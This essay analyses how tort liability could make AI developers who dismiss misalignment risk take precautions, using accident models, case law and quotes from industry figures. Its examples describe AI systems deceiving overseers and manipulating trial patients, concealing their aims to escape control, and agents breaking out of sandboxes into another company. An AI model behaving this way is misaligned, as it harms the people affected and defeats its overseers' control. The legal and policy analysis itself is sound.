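# Liability law as an incentive for AI developers who dismiss misalignment risk

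## How liability is meant to make developers careful, and where disbelief gets in the way

Liability law determines who pays when one party harms another. It compensates the injured person and gives anyone who expects to pay for an accident a reason to prevent it. Some legal scholars and lawmakers want to use this incentive to make companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) more careful. One danger that concerns them is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, possibly while appearing to behave as intended.

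Liability gives a company a financial reason to take a precaution when the precaution costs less than the liability payments the company expects it to prevent. The company estimates those payments itself, so managers who put the chance of misalignment near zero expect to pay almost nothing for it, however severe the statute. Several prominent people in the industry hold roughly that view. Anyone drafting or evaluating a liability rule for AI therefore needs to know how it would affect such developers.

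### The legal tools

The relevant liability rules come mostly from tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. A cyclist who sues the driver who hit her brings a tort claim, as does a patient who sues a careless surgeon. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Weil, a law professor who proposes using tort law against catastrophic AI risk, for the economic case. It starts from harm to third parties, as when a company sells a customer an AI product that hurts somebody else. Economists call that loss an externality because it falls on someone outside the sale and the price does not reflect it. A recent example may be the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks on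 their own, broke into the company in July 2026.

A party that must pay for the harm it causes has reason to consider that harm when deciding what to do. A driver who must pay for anyone she hits has reason to put her phone away and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. Weil thinks liability suits AI better than climate change because harm from AI will often come from a particular system and the company behind it, while a flood can't be traced to a single source of emissions.

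The standard of liability determines which harms the company pays for. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. A driver who runs someone over while texting is liable, for example, but would not be if the same accident happened despite careful driving. Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for defects in what it sells, such as a phone battery that catches fire. Under strict liability, defendants pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. In the US, this standard applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which stay very risky despite reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of flying rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. He wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, as abnormally dangerous too. When he wrote, in 2024,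 he considered negligence the only route clearly open to a claimant.

Compensatory damages cover the claimant's loss, such as a hospital bill and the wages lost during recovery. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, for example when a manufacturer hides a defect it knows to be lethal. American law reserves them for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their ratio to the compensation. Weil would loosen those limits so that courts could make developers pay for catastrophes that their systems risked but did not cause. Judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and whether punitive damages are available, while juries normally decide whether the defendant was careless and how much it owes.

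Several companies are often involved in making and selling an AI product. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it, the victim can in principle sue all three. In most states she can collect the whole judgment from any one of them that the court holds liable, and that company must then recover the others' shares itself.

### What misalignment looks like

Engineers train a modern AI system on data and feedback and then test it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so its aims can differ from the ones they meant to give it. In Weil's example, a company assigns an AI system to run a clinical trial of a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects, and the system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. Instead of reporting this to the people overseeing it, the system manipulates patients into taking part. Some of them suffer badly, and they sue.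 Neither the drug company nor the system's developer wanted any deceit. That separates the case from misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, for example by using a chatbot to run a scam.

The system in this story reveals its misalignment while the damage is still limited, and its owner will probably reprogram it or shut it down. Weil worries more about a system that understands its own situation better and serves its users faithfully until it sees a chance to break free of human control. Ordinary testing might not detect its misalignment, and the first visible harm could be too large for any court to deal with.

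### Four kinds of dismissal

Yann LeCun became the standard example of a disbelieving developer while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He is now executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about AI, but LeCun told Forlini that he does not worry "at all" about it wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. Statements like these reflect several different beliefs, and each belief poses a different obstacle to a liability rule.

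The strongest form of disbelief is that an AI takeover cannot happen. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called the idea science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that AI improves gradually and field by field, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule over people. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, rejected a related idea in 2024: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most mental work. "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI," he said, as Hogg reported in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (2024). Some academics agree. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning now at a French research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, though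 he would not call the idea absurd.

LeCun's argument that AI will progress gradually is a serious objection to the idea of a sudden takeover. It does not rule out the harm in the clinical trial, because an AI needs no superhuman ability to manipulate a few dozen patients. A developer who concludes that there will be no misalignment because there will be no takeover also dismisses these smaller harms, which are the ones courts can handle.

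A milder view is that the danger is far off. LeCun said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that current methods are "not going to take us to human-level AI for quite a while". At the VivaTech conference he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He has put his career behind this view at AMI Labs, which builds a different kind of system. In Seoul he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters for a liability rule because an agent needs skill with software to break into another company's computers.

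Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, prefers existing laws to new AI regulation. He gave a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030, as Revell reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (2026). Taken literally, that estimate doesn't cover anything after 2030 or any harm short of the end of the world, so it isn't a forecast of no accidents.

Another belief is that developers would notice problems early and fix them. At VivaTech, LeCun compared AI to email, which brought spam and scams that people then dealt with. In Seoul he added that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. According to Kumar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*, Huang likewise thinks the industry can manage the risks if it secures its products before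 release. The history of aviation gives this view some support, since engineers made flying safe largely by learning from failures. But this method requires faults that are visible while they are still small, as spam is. If a system concealed its aims until it could act on them, developers would have no early failures to learn from.

The last kind of dismissal is the belief that it could happen to other companies but not one's own. In September 2026 Mensch called the American debate over AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026). He said that agents given many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral gives its business customers monitoring for that purpose. LeCun explains the Hugging Face incident in much the same way. He told Forlini that the agents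 were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them during tests. He calls such incidents "totally preventable". He has some support from inside the industry, because an OpenAI safety researcher had named the labs' weak grasp of security as a main danger that same week.

Among developers who have read the incident reports, the most common form of disbelief may be the belief that accidents happen only to careless rivals. A developer can believe this without any theory about superintelligence. A company pays for its own accidents, so it can accept that the industry has a problem and still expect to pay nothing. This belief is probably also the most open to argument, because someone who blames a rival's carelessness already agrees that harm occurs and that care prevents it.

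All three men distrust the people who issue the warnings. Huang suspects ulterior motives, as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). Mensch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop competitors catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). LeCun told Axios that chief executives have a vested interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, but it gives rivals grounds to discount it, so another warning from the same companies is unlikely to change a disbeliever's estimate of the risk.

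### Two reasons for building unsafely

A developer may know the risk but not bear its cost. In the interview with Filan, Weil gives the example of a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The expected gain is $50 billion. US agencies value one life at $10 million, a figure Filan mentions, so the loss of eight billion lives comes to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. If the company's profit equals the whole benefit to the world, the bet costs the world $30 billion on average. But the company cannot lose more than it has. If it is worth $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything costs it $1 million on average, so it takes the bet.

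Liability is the standard way to make a company account for the harm it may cause others. If the company has to pay for the expected harm, it should weigh the risk much as society would, though collecting damages for an extinction is a separate problem. Some developers already acknowledge the risk, as Weil points out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Their companies may still take too much risk, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

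Liability can also fail to make a developer careful because the developer does not believe in the risk. A developer that puts the probability of harm at zero expects to pay nothing under any liability rule, and partial disbelief reduces the expected payment in proportion. People in AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what its makers intend. Weil says liability creates a "misalignment tax", which he hopes is larger. A company can read the alignment tax off its budget, but it has to guess the misalignment tax, and its guess depends on how likely it thinks harm is.

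Filan asked Weil how much of the danger comes from misplaced incentives and how much from misjudgement. Weil said liability would make people at Anthropic, and some at OpenAI and DeepMind, more cautious, but conceded that LeCun, then at Meta, would be less worried and that liability alone would not change that. Weil proposed requiring insurance, so that a second, more cautious party has to judge the risk.

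A developer may be careless because others would bear the cost of the harm, or because it thinks the harm is unlikely. These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. They produce the same conduct, both can exist in one company, and a developer has reason to claim disbelief if acknowledging the risk would be expensive. But they need different remedies. Making the developer pay for the harm is enough to address the first cause. Addressing the second requires changing the developer's estimate of the risk or substituting someone else's.

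Neither cause applies when a developer accepts the best available risk estimate and that estimate is wrong. Weil's example is a system that looked safe given everything anyone could have known and then killed everyone. He says no policy short of an outright ban on building such systems solves that case.

### The decisions at stake

Liability could change how much a developer tests a system, what safeguards it installs, when it releases the system and whether it builds it at all. Weil cares most about the last two. If a company thinks that deploying a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to wait six months for better interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a model). In some cases he wants it to hold the system back until safety techniques improve, because current best practice may not be good enough. Developers sometimes do hold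 systems back. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Constantin reports that Mistral has no plans to slow down.

Disbelief affects some of the four decisions more than others. Monitoring, sandboxes and security tests also stop ordinary hacking and reassure customers, so a developer has reasons to pay for them whatever it thinks of misalignment. The dismissers' conduct and advice fit this. Mensch's company supplies monitoring, LeCun complains of leaky sandboxes, and Nvidia is stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). None of the three men wants the industry to slow down. A six-month delay loses a developer revenue and perhaps its competitive position, and the main benefit is a lower chance of a harm that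 these men do not expect.

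## Measuring how far disbelief weakens the incentive

A developer can doubt a risk without dismissing it, so anyone drafting a liability rule needs to know how much doubt a developer can have before the rule stops being effective. The standard economic model of accidents gives a rough answer if it uses the developer's own estimate of the risk instead of the correct one.

### The accident model

The model concerns a company that must decide how much precaution to take. More precaution costs more and makes an accident less likely. If *x* is the level of precaution, *c(x)* its cost, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level and *H* the harm an accident does, then accidents cost society

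*c(x) + p(x)H*

in total. The best level of precaution makes this sum as small as possible, which means spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. American courts can use much the same comparison to decide whether a defendant was careless. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a defendant was careless if it left out a precaution that cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent.

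Strict liability makes the company pay *H* for every accident, so its expected cost equals society's, and minimising one minimises the other. Negligence instead gives the company reason to meet whatever standard the court sets. In *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019) call it a bedrock result that the two rules work equally well, at least where victims cannot prevent the accident, the amount of the activity does not change and courts set the standard correctly.

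That result needs some generous assumptions. The textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* lists five: decision makers are rational, there is no safety regulation, nobody has insurance, every injurer can pay in full, and lawsuits cost nothing. The company must also know *p(x)*, and a sceptical developer uses a lower figure. The belief factor, *b*, is the developer's estimate of a risk divided by the best available estimate. A developer with a *b* of 0.01 thinks the risk a hundred times smaller than the best estimate, and under strict liability it minimises

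*c(x) + b p(x)H*.

The cost of precaution is the same as before. Only the benefit shrinks.

A low *b* can come from doubts about how bad an accident would be as well as how likely it is. If a developer thinks an accident is half as likely as the best estimate and a fifth as harmful, its *b* is 0.1. In *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, Mondello (2013) studied injurers who are unsure how much a major accident would cost. He found that they take the same level of care under strict liability and negligence, and that neither rule produces the best level.

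### A $20 million precaution

Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on closer monitoring of its agents to cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $25 million. This $75 million reduction exceeds the cost of the monitoring, so the developer ought to buy it. A developer who accepted the best estimate would do so under either rule.

Under strict liability, a sceptical developer expects monitoring to save it *b* times $75 million. The monitoring costs $20 million, so the developer buys it if *b* is above 20/75, or about 0.27. A developer who thinks the risk is half as large as the best estimate (*b* = 0.5) still buys it, but one who thinks the risk is a fifth as large (*b* = 0.2) does not.

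Negligence can still motivate developers whose disbelief is slightly stronger. Under Hand's formula, leaving out the monitoring is negligent because the monitoring costs $20 million and would prevent $75 million in expected harm. So a developer who leaves it out expects to pay *b* times $100 million in damages, while one who installs it expects to pay none, even for accidents that still happen. The threshold is therefore 20/100, or 0.20. The extra incentive comes from the remaining $25 million of expected harm, which the victims bear if the developer is careful.

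This advantage depends on claimants proving the carelessness. If courts would find it only half the time, the developer expects to save *b* times $50 million by taking care, and the threshold rises to 0.40. Negligence does better than strict liability in this example only if courts find the breach more than three-quarters of the time. Causation can also remove the advantage, because a careless defendant should pay only for harm that care would have prevented, and a quarter of these accidents would have happened anyway. If courts could identify those accidents, the developer would expect to save *b* times $75 million by taking care, the same as under strict liability, and the threshold would return to 0.27.

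| Rule | Expected liability the precaution removes (best estimate) | Developer buys if *b* exceeds | Saving expected at *b* = 0.01 | Damages needed at *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $75 million | 0.27 | $750,000 | 27 times the harm |
| Negligence, court always finds the breach | $100 million | 0.20 | $1 million | 20 times the harm |
| Negligence, court finds it half the time | $50 million | 0.40 | $500,000 | 40 times the harm |

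At a *b* of 0.01, neither rule would lead the developer to take the $20 million precaution, which would save it $1 million at most. It might still take a cheaper one, since under strict liability a developer with this *b* takes any precaution whose benefit is more than a hundred times its cost. Liability probably can't get such a developer to do much else.

Many precautions can also be taken to varying degrees, and disbelief then reduces care gradually under strict liability. Chakravarty and colleagues use a simple version of the model in which each unit of care prevents the same amount of harm but costs more than the unit before. Care under strict liability is then proportional to *b*, so a developer who believes in half the risk takes half the ideal care. Under negligence, the developer takes ideal care until *b* falls to a critical value, and then its care drops to the strict-liability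 level. If ideal care would prevent three-quarters of the harm, the critical value is about 0.45. This is higher than 0.20 partly because care costs more relative to its benefit in this version, and partly because the developer can now take some care rather than none.

### Raising the damages

Lawmakers could try to offset a developer's disbelief by multiplying the damages. If the developer divides the risk by a hundred (*b* = 0.01), courts applying strict liability would have to award about $133 billion for a $5 billion accident, or 27 times the harm, to make the monitoring worth buying. The multiple is 2.7 at a *b* of 0.1 and 267 at 0.001. These multiples are enough to get the developer to buy the monitoring, but to make it weigh every precaution as society would, the multiple has to be 1/*b*, which is 100 at a *b* of 0.01.

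Developers who believe in the risk would face the same awards. With $133 billion at stake, a believer expects the monitoring to save it $2 billion, so it would pay up to that much for something worth $75 million to society. Even with the monitoring in place, it would expect to pay $667 million for accidents whose expected harm is $25 million, and so might drop a useful product. In *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016) mention that excessive care may lead firms to abandon projects that would benefit society. The burden would also fall on the wrong companies, since the most careful developers would take the threat of liability most seriously.

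Large multiples cause fewer problems under negligence, because a developer who believes in the risk can avoid the award by meeting the standard. But courts judge a company by the care it took, even if it meant to take more. The textbook chapter gives the example of a motorist who aims for 65 miles per hour where the limit is 70, lets her attention slip, and has an accident at 73. She is liable although she meant to drive safely. Anyone who knows that such lapses happen will aim to take more care than the law requires, to leave a margin for error, and an award of 20 times the harm would give careful developers reason to leave a very wide margin.

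In principle, a court could set a separate multiple for each developer, but it would need to know each developer's *b*. Public statements are a poor guide because a phrase like "zero concerns" doesn't specify a probability, and if the multiple depended on stated beliefs, a sceptic could lower its damages by claiming to be worried. A single multiple for the whole industry must be a compromise between developers who need a large one and developers who need none.

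If *b* is exactly zero, no multiple works. Long before that point, the award is likely to exceed what the company could pay.

### Why injurers misjudge risk, and what economists recommend

The textbook chapter draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that most people cannot accurately estimate the probability of rare events and tend to treat low probabilities as zero. Someone who treats a risk as zero takes no precaution against it. For well-publicised potential catastrophes, such as accidents at nuclear power plants, people instead exaggerated the danger.

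Either finding could apply to AI. A sceptic can reply that films and headlines have made an AI takeover vivid, which inflates everyone else's estimate. If he is right, his own *b* is higher than it looks, because the estimate in its denominator is too high. A court would have to settle on such an estimate after hearing rival experts. Weil told Filan that the jury should ask what risk the people who trained and deployed the system ought to have seen at the time, not how likely AI is to cause human extinction in general. That question is narrower but will still be hard to answer for a kind of accident that has rarely happened.

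People can also know the accurate statistics for a risk and still believe it is less likely to materialise for them than for others. *Beyond Liability* (Parisi and Luppi, 2009) describes how this optimism bias leads people to take excessive risks despite the threat of liability. Mensch's view that accidents come from the negligence of competitors resembles this bias, which suggests that the view may be harder to change than it first appears.

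With a new technology, often nobody knows the probabilities. Economists call this ambiguity, and it does not by itself make people careless. In the model that Chakravarty and Kelsey use, a person has an estimate *p* of the chance of an accident but does not fully trust it, and gives some extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. The weight on an accident becomes

*(1 − δ)p + δα*,

where *δ* measures how little the person trusts the estimate and *α* runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist. For the optimist this leaves *(1 − δ)p*, so *1 − δ* does the same work as *b*. But take someone who half trusts an estimate of 2% and is only slightly pessimistic, with an *α* of 0.1. This person acts as if the chance were 6%. "Nobody knows" is therefore a poor argument for doing nothing. It leads to less care only if one also assumes that the unknown will turn out well.

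Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, applied this approach to accidents that only the injurer can prevent. He found that optimists generally take less care as ambiguity grows and pessimists take more. Neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient, but negligence is more robust to ambiguity. Chakravarty and Kelsey, who extended the analysis to accidents that victims can also help prevent, explain why. Under negligence, an injurer's expected costs jump when its care falls below the legal standard, so it keeps to the standard unless it is very optimistic. They also warn that although most people in experiments avoid unknown odds, a minority seek them out. This is most common when people face losses or very unlikely events, so it is relevant to catastrophes.

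Chakravarty and Kelsey also propose their own liability rule. Victims would bear losses up to a threshold, and above it the injurer would pay for the loss plus a fine that goes to the victim. The fine works because injurers who dislike ambiguity give extra weight to the worst outcome. A very optimistic developer gives that outcome too little weight, so the rule would have the least effect on the developers who most need the incentive.

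*Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2024) comes closest to modelling a sceptical developer and a worried public. In Franzoni's model, the two sides hold different beliefs, both reasonable and consistent with the evidence. Under strict liability, the injurer's care depends on its own beliefs. Under negligence, he argues, courts should set the standard of care by the victims' beliefs, because victims bear the risk once the injurer complies with it.

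He also separates doubts about the size of a risk from doubts about whether precautions work, which a single belief factor combines. A developer might accept the 2% chance of an accident but think the monitoring would only cut it to 1.9%. Under strict liability, it expects the monitoring to save it $5 million and doesn't buy it. Under negligence, it buys the monitoring because doing so protects it from liability whether or not the monitoring prevents accidents. If developers fear accidents but think the proposed safeguards are useless, a drafter has good reason to prefer a rule that specifies a required level of care.

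When the injurer is the more optimistic party, Franzoni recommends strict liability with damages above the harm, and he mentions AI among the new products to which this might apply. The extra damages are meant to benefit victims, who value them at more than they cost the company because they think a payout more likely. The recommendation therefore does not directly support multiplying damages to offset a developer's scepticism. Franzoni assumes that lawmakers can find out what both sides believe, and he accepts that very large awards could cause more spending on precautions than any belief would justify. He also recognises that an injurer who is highly optimistic about the risk and doubtful about precautions may ignore a negligence standard and accept liability. He sets this case aside because a lawmaker who respects both sides' beliefs would then prefer strict liability, but it is the main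 case for a lawmaker who thinks the developer is wrong.

A *b* of zero is also a problem because ordinary learning cannot change it. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Chakravarty and colleagues consider people who give a harm no probability because it has never occurred to them. Their example is that nobody in the 1980s knew that supporting anti-Soviet fighters in Afghanistan could lead to the destruction of the World Trade Center. In their account, people who discover a new possibility give it some probability and keep the relative odds of everything else the same. A developer might put the chance of no trouble at 90% and of a minor outage at 10%, then learn that an agent can escape and put the chance of that at 2%. The first two figures would become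 88.2% and 9.8%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one.

Liability cannot prevent the first accident of this kind, but other companies can learn from the resulting lawsuit that the harm is possible. Under negligence, the court also has to set a standard of care, from which they can infer how large the risk is, whereas under strict liability they must work that out for themselves. This gives negligence an advantage for hazards that developers have overlooked. It is less useful for LeCun, who has heard the arguments about AI takeover many times and rejects them. He might conclude from a court's standard only that the court had accepted those arguments.

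In Luppi and Parisi's (2016) model of optimistic injurers and victims, the best way to correct optimism may often be to "forgive" it and shield the optimist from liability. This seems unlikely to work for misalignment, because bystanders cannot monitor a developer's agents and a developer free of liability would have even less reason to do so. In the $20 million example, forgiveness would remove the incentive for moderate sceptics as well as extreme ones.

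### Fear of being sued

A developer may think misalignment is science fiction and still worry that jurors will believe in it. It may also expect lawsuits over harm it did not cause or blames on a customer. Such suits hurt even a defendant who wins, through legal fees, bad publicity and discovery (the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant documents). The simple model leaves all this out because its litigation costs are set to zero.

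Let *F* be the amount by which the developer expects the monitoring to reduce these costs. Under strict liability, the developer buys the monitoring if *b* times $75 million, plus *F*, is more than $20 million. If *b* is 0.01, *F* must be more than $19.25 million. A developer who sees a 10% chance of a lawsuit costing it $200 million, and thinks the monitoring would prevent that suit, has an *F* of $20 million and buys. If it thinks the monitoring would only halve the chance, *F* is $10 million and it does not buy.

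An executive who is optimistic about AI can thus still be pessimistic about how courts will treat the company. Chakravarty and Kelsey find that injurers who dislike ambiguity have a strong incentive to meet a negligence standard, because doing so protects them from an uncertain liability. That could make a sceptical developer behave carefully without changing its mind about the risk. But a company that fears lawsuits has reason to do whatever prevents them. It might install the monitoring, or it might hire more lawyers, write broader disclaimers and discourage its engineers from putting their worries in emails. A drafter who relies on this fear should check that the cheapest way to avoid being sued also helps avoid the accident.

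### Ordinary failures with the same remedy

The monitoring may also catch hackers and misconfigured servers, and a developer who dismisses misalignment still counts that part of the benefit in full. Suppose its *b* is 0.01 for misalignment and 1 for ordinary failures. Under strict liability, it buys the monitoring if ordinary failures account for at least 26% of the $75 million benefit. Under negligence with a reliable court, it buys the monitoring if they account for at least 19% of the expected harm.

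This overlap helps much less with a delayed release. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $1 billion and reduce expected harm from misalignment by $2 billion and from ordinary failures by $100 million. The delay would be worthwhile for society. But the sceptic counts only $20 million of the first benefit and all of the second, and so weighs a $120 million benefit against a $1 billion cost. A developer can therefore have a high *b* for one safety measure and a very low one for another, so a drafter should estimate *b* separately for each decision the rule is meant to influence.

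### Other people in the company

The model has a single decision maker, but a real company's directors, lenders and staff may disagree with its chief executive. If half of a board has a *b* of 0.01 and the other half 0.6, and the board acts on the average of about 0.3, it buys the monitoring under strict liability. If the chief executive controls the board, the decision depends on the chief executive's *b* instead.

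Lenders have a different reason to want the monitoring. Suppose a bank has lent the developer $500 million and would lose all of it if a $5 billion judgment bankrupted the company. On the best estimate, the monitoring saves the bank $7.5 million in expected losses, and the bank pays none of its $20 million cost. The bank therefore has a strong reason to make the monitoring a condition of the loan, unless the developer can borrow as cheaply from a bank that doesn't require it. Insurers would have to pay the victims, so they could lose more than lenders and have more reason to make their own estimate.

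These other voices are likely to be weakest at companies whose founders dismiss misalignment risk, which is where a drafter most needs them. People choose where to work and invest partly by what they believe, and founders can choose their staff and backers. LeCun's AMI Labs, for example, may well attract people who share his view of AI's dangers.

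## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

If nobody inside a company challenges its founder's view of the risk, a court may do so after an accident. Under negligence, the court uses its own estimate of the danger to decide what a careful developer would have done, a judgment that strict liability doesn't require. Most of the arguments for and against each standard follow from this difference.

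### Honest disbelief is no defence

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), English judges considered a defendant who had made light of a danger, and American courts still apply their rule. The defendant, a farmer named Menlove, had built a haystack near the boundary of his land. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire by itself. Opinions differed on how likely that was, but over five weeks people repeatedly warned him of the danger. When someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed two cottages belonging to Vaughan.

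Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. The judges rejected this rule, which Chief Justice Tindal said would be as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual", and held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. A sincere belief that misalignment is science fiction would not excuse a developer from this standard either, although its sincerity might help it avoid punitive damages for recklessness.

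The developer's better defence is that its disbelief was reasonable. Tindal treated it as well known that hay can catch fire, whereas an AI developer could call a Turing Award winner to testify that an AI takeover is science fiction. But the court would consider the harm that actually occurred. Patients whom an AI system had manipulated into joining a drug trial would need to show that a careful developer would have foreseen that kind of deception, which they could do without mentioning a takeover. Earlier incidents and warnings from the developer's own staff would help them. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a developer will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent leaving its test environment.

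Menlove had also insured his stock, and one of the judges took his remark to mean that he was relying on the insurance. He may therefore have understood the risk and not cared. The court did not have to determine whether he understood it, and a court judging an AI developer would not have to either.

### How a court decides what care required

American developers must already take reasonable care not to injure anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, or to damage their property, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explained in Lawfare. This duty does not come from a contract, so it protects bystanders as well as customers.

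The cost-benefit test for reasonable care comes from Hand's (1947) decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than *PL*, the probability of an accident times the loss. The case concerned a barge that broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody else knew it was leaking. Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, because the harbor was crowded in wartime and tugs were constantly moving barges. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

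The same precaution can be necessary in one setting and excessive in another. A court might expect closer monitoring from a developer whose agent can move money than from one whose chatbot only drafts letters.

The main advantage of negligence for dealing with sceptics is that the *P* in this test is the court's estimate. A developer can learn what courts expect and install the monitoring while still believing that it is pointless. It must still see some chance of being sued, so negligence has little effect on a developer whose *b* is close to zero. Official guidance can make the standard easier to follow. Weil told Filan that ignoring guidelines from the US standards agency NIST would be evidence of negligence, though not conclusive. Breaking a binding safety regulation would automatically count as negligence.

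### When the whole industry is sceptical

A developer might defend itself by showing that it did what other developers do. The owner of two tugs tried something similar in *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). The tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of radio weather forecasts. The two tugs missed the forecasts because the masters' own radios, the only ones aboard, were not working. Only one towing company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

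Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice usually shows what care requires, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must make the final decision. A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection. Since some in the trade had thought it necessary, he could say that they were right and the others were "too slack".

One cautious company can thus raise the standard of care for its rivals. If a developer monitors its agents closely at a reasonable cost, claimants can cite that practice against one that doesn't. They could cite Mistral's monitoring for business customers, whatever its chief executive thinks of the safety debate.

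Industry custom still influences courts. If most developers are sceptics, ordinary practice will include few precautions against misalignment, and the industry's experts will testify that this is normal. Hand could point to a working radio and to tug masters who had sheltered from the same storm, but a claimant facing an industry of sceptics may have no comparable evidence. A jury may also hesitate to demand more than any company has done.

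### Naming a precaution that would have worked

To prove negligence, a claimant normally has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this will be extremely difficult in AI cases, and that under current law "don't build it" and "don't deploy it" do not count as reasonable steps. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software in general because it is hard to say what standard of care a developer should meet.

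Weil gives the example of a company that carries out all the standard training and safety tests before releasing a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a massive scam. He thinks the company is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. Misalignment makes the claimant's task even harder. If a system behaved well in every test because it was concealing its aims, the claimant has to name a test it would have failed.

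The patients in the clinical trial have a better chance under negligence, because someone could have phoned a sample of them and asked what the AI system had told them, which would probably have exposed the deception. Negligence can work well when an established check would catch a new kind of fault, but it works badly if the only effective precaution was to wait for better safety techniques.

Weil compares the second situation to a road accident. If he hits someone with his SUV, the court will consider whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Economists distinguish the level of care (how carefully someone does something) from the level of activity (whether and how much they do it). Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains that courts and juries are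 poorly equipped to decide whether someone should have engaged in an activity at all.

For an AI developer, testing and monitoring are mostly matters of care, while building and releasing a system are mostly matters of activity. Negligence therefore tends not to cover decisions to build and release, where a developer who dismisses misalignment risk has the least other reason to be cautious. The line between care and activity is not sharp, though. Releasing a system to a hundred customers before offering it to a million looks like a form of care, and a claimant might persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have started with the smaller release.

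### Proving fault from the outside

Much of the evidence in a negligence case would be in the company's training records, test results and logs of what the system did. The claimant can obtain these through discovery, but she has to know what to request and pay experts to interpret them. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, many tort scholars have concluded that proving negligence or a product defect will ordinarily be infeasible because AI decisions are so opaque. They see this as a reason for strict liability.

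Courts can make negligence easier to prove without going as far as strict liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. This kind of inference is traditionally called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Simons thinks difficulty of proof is a weak argument for strict liability, because courts can use such inferences or make the defendant prove that it took care.

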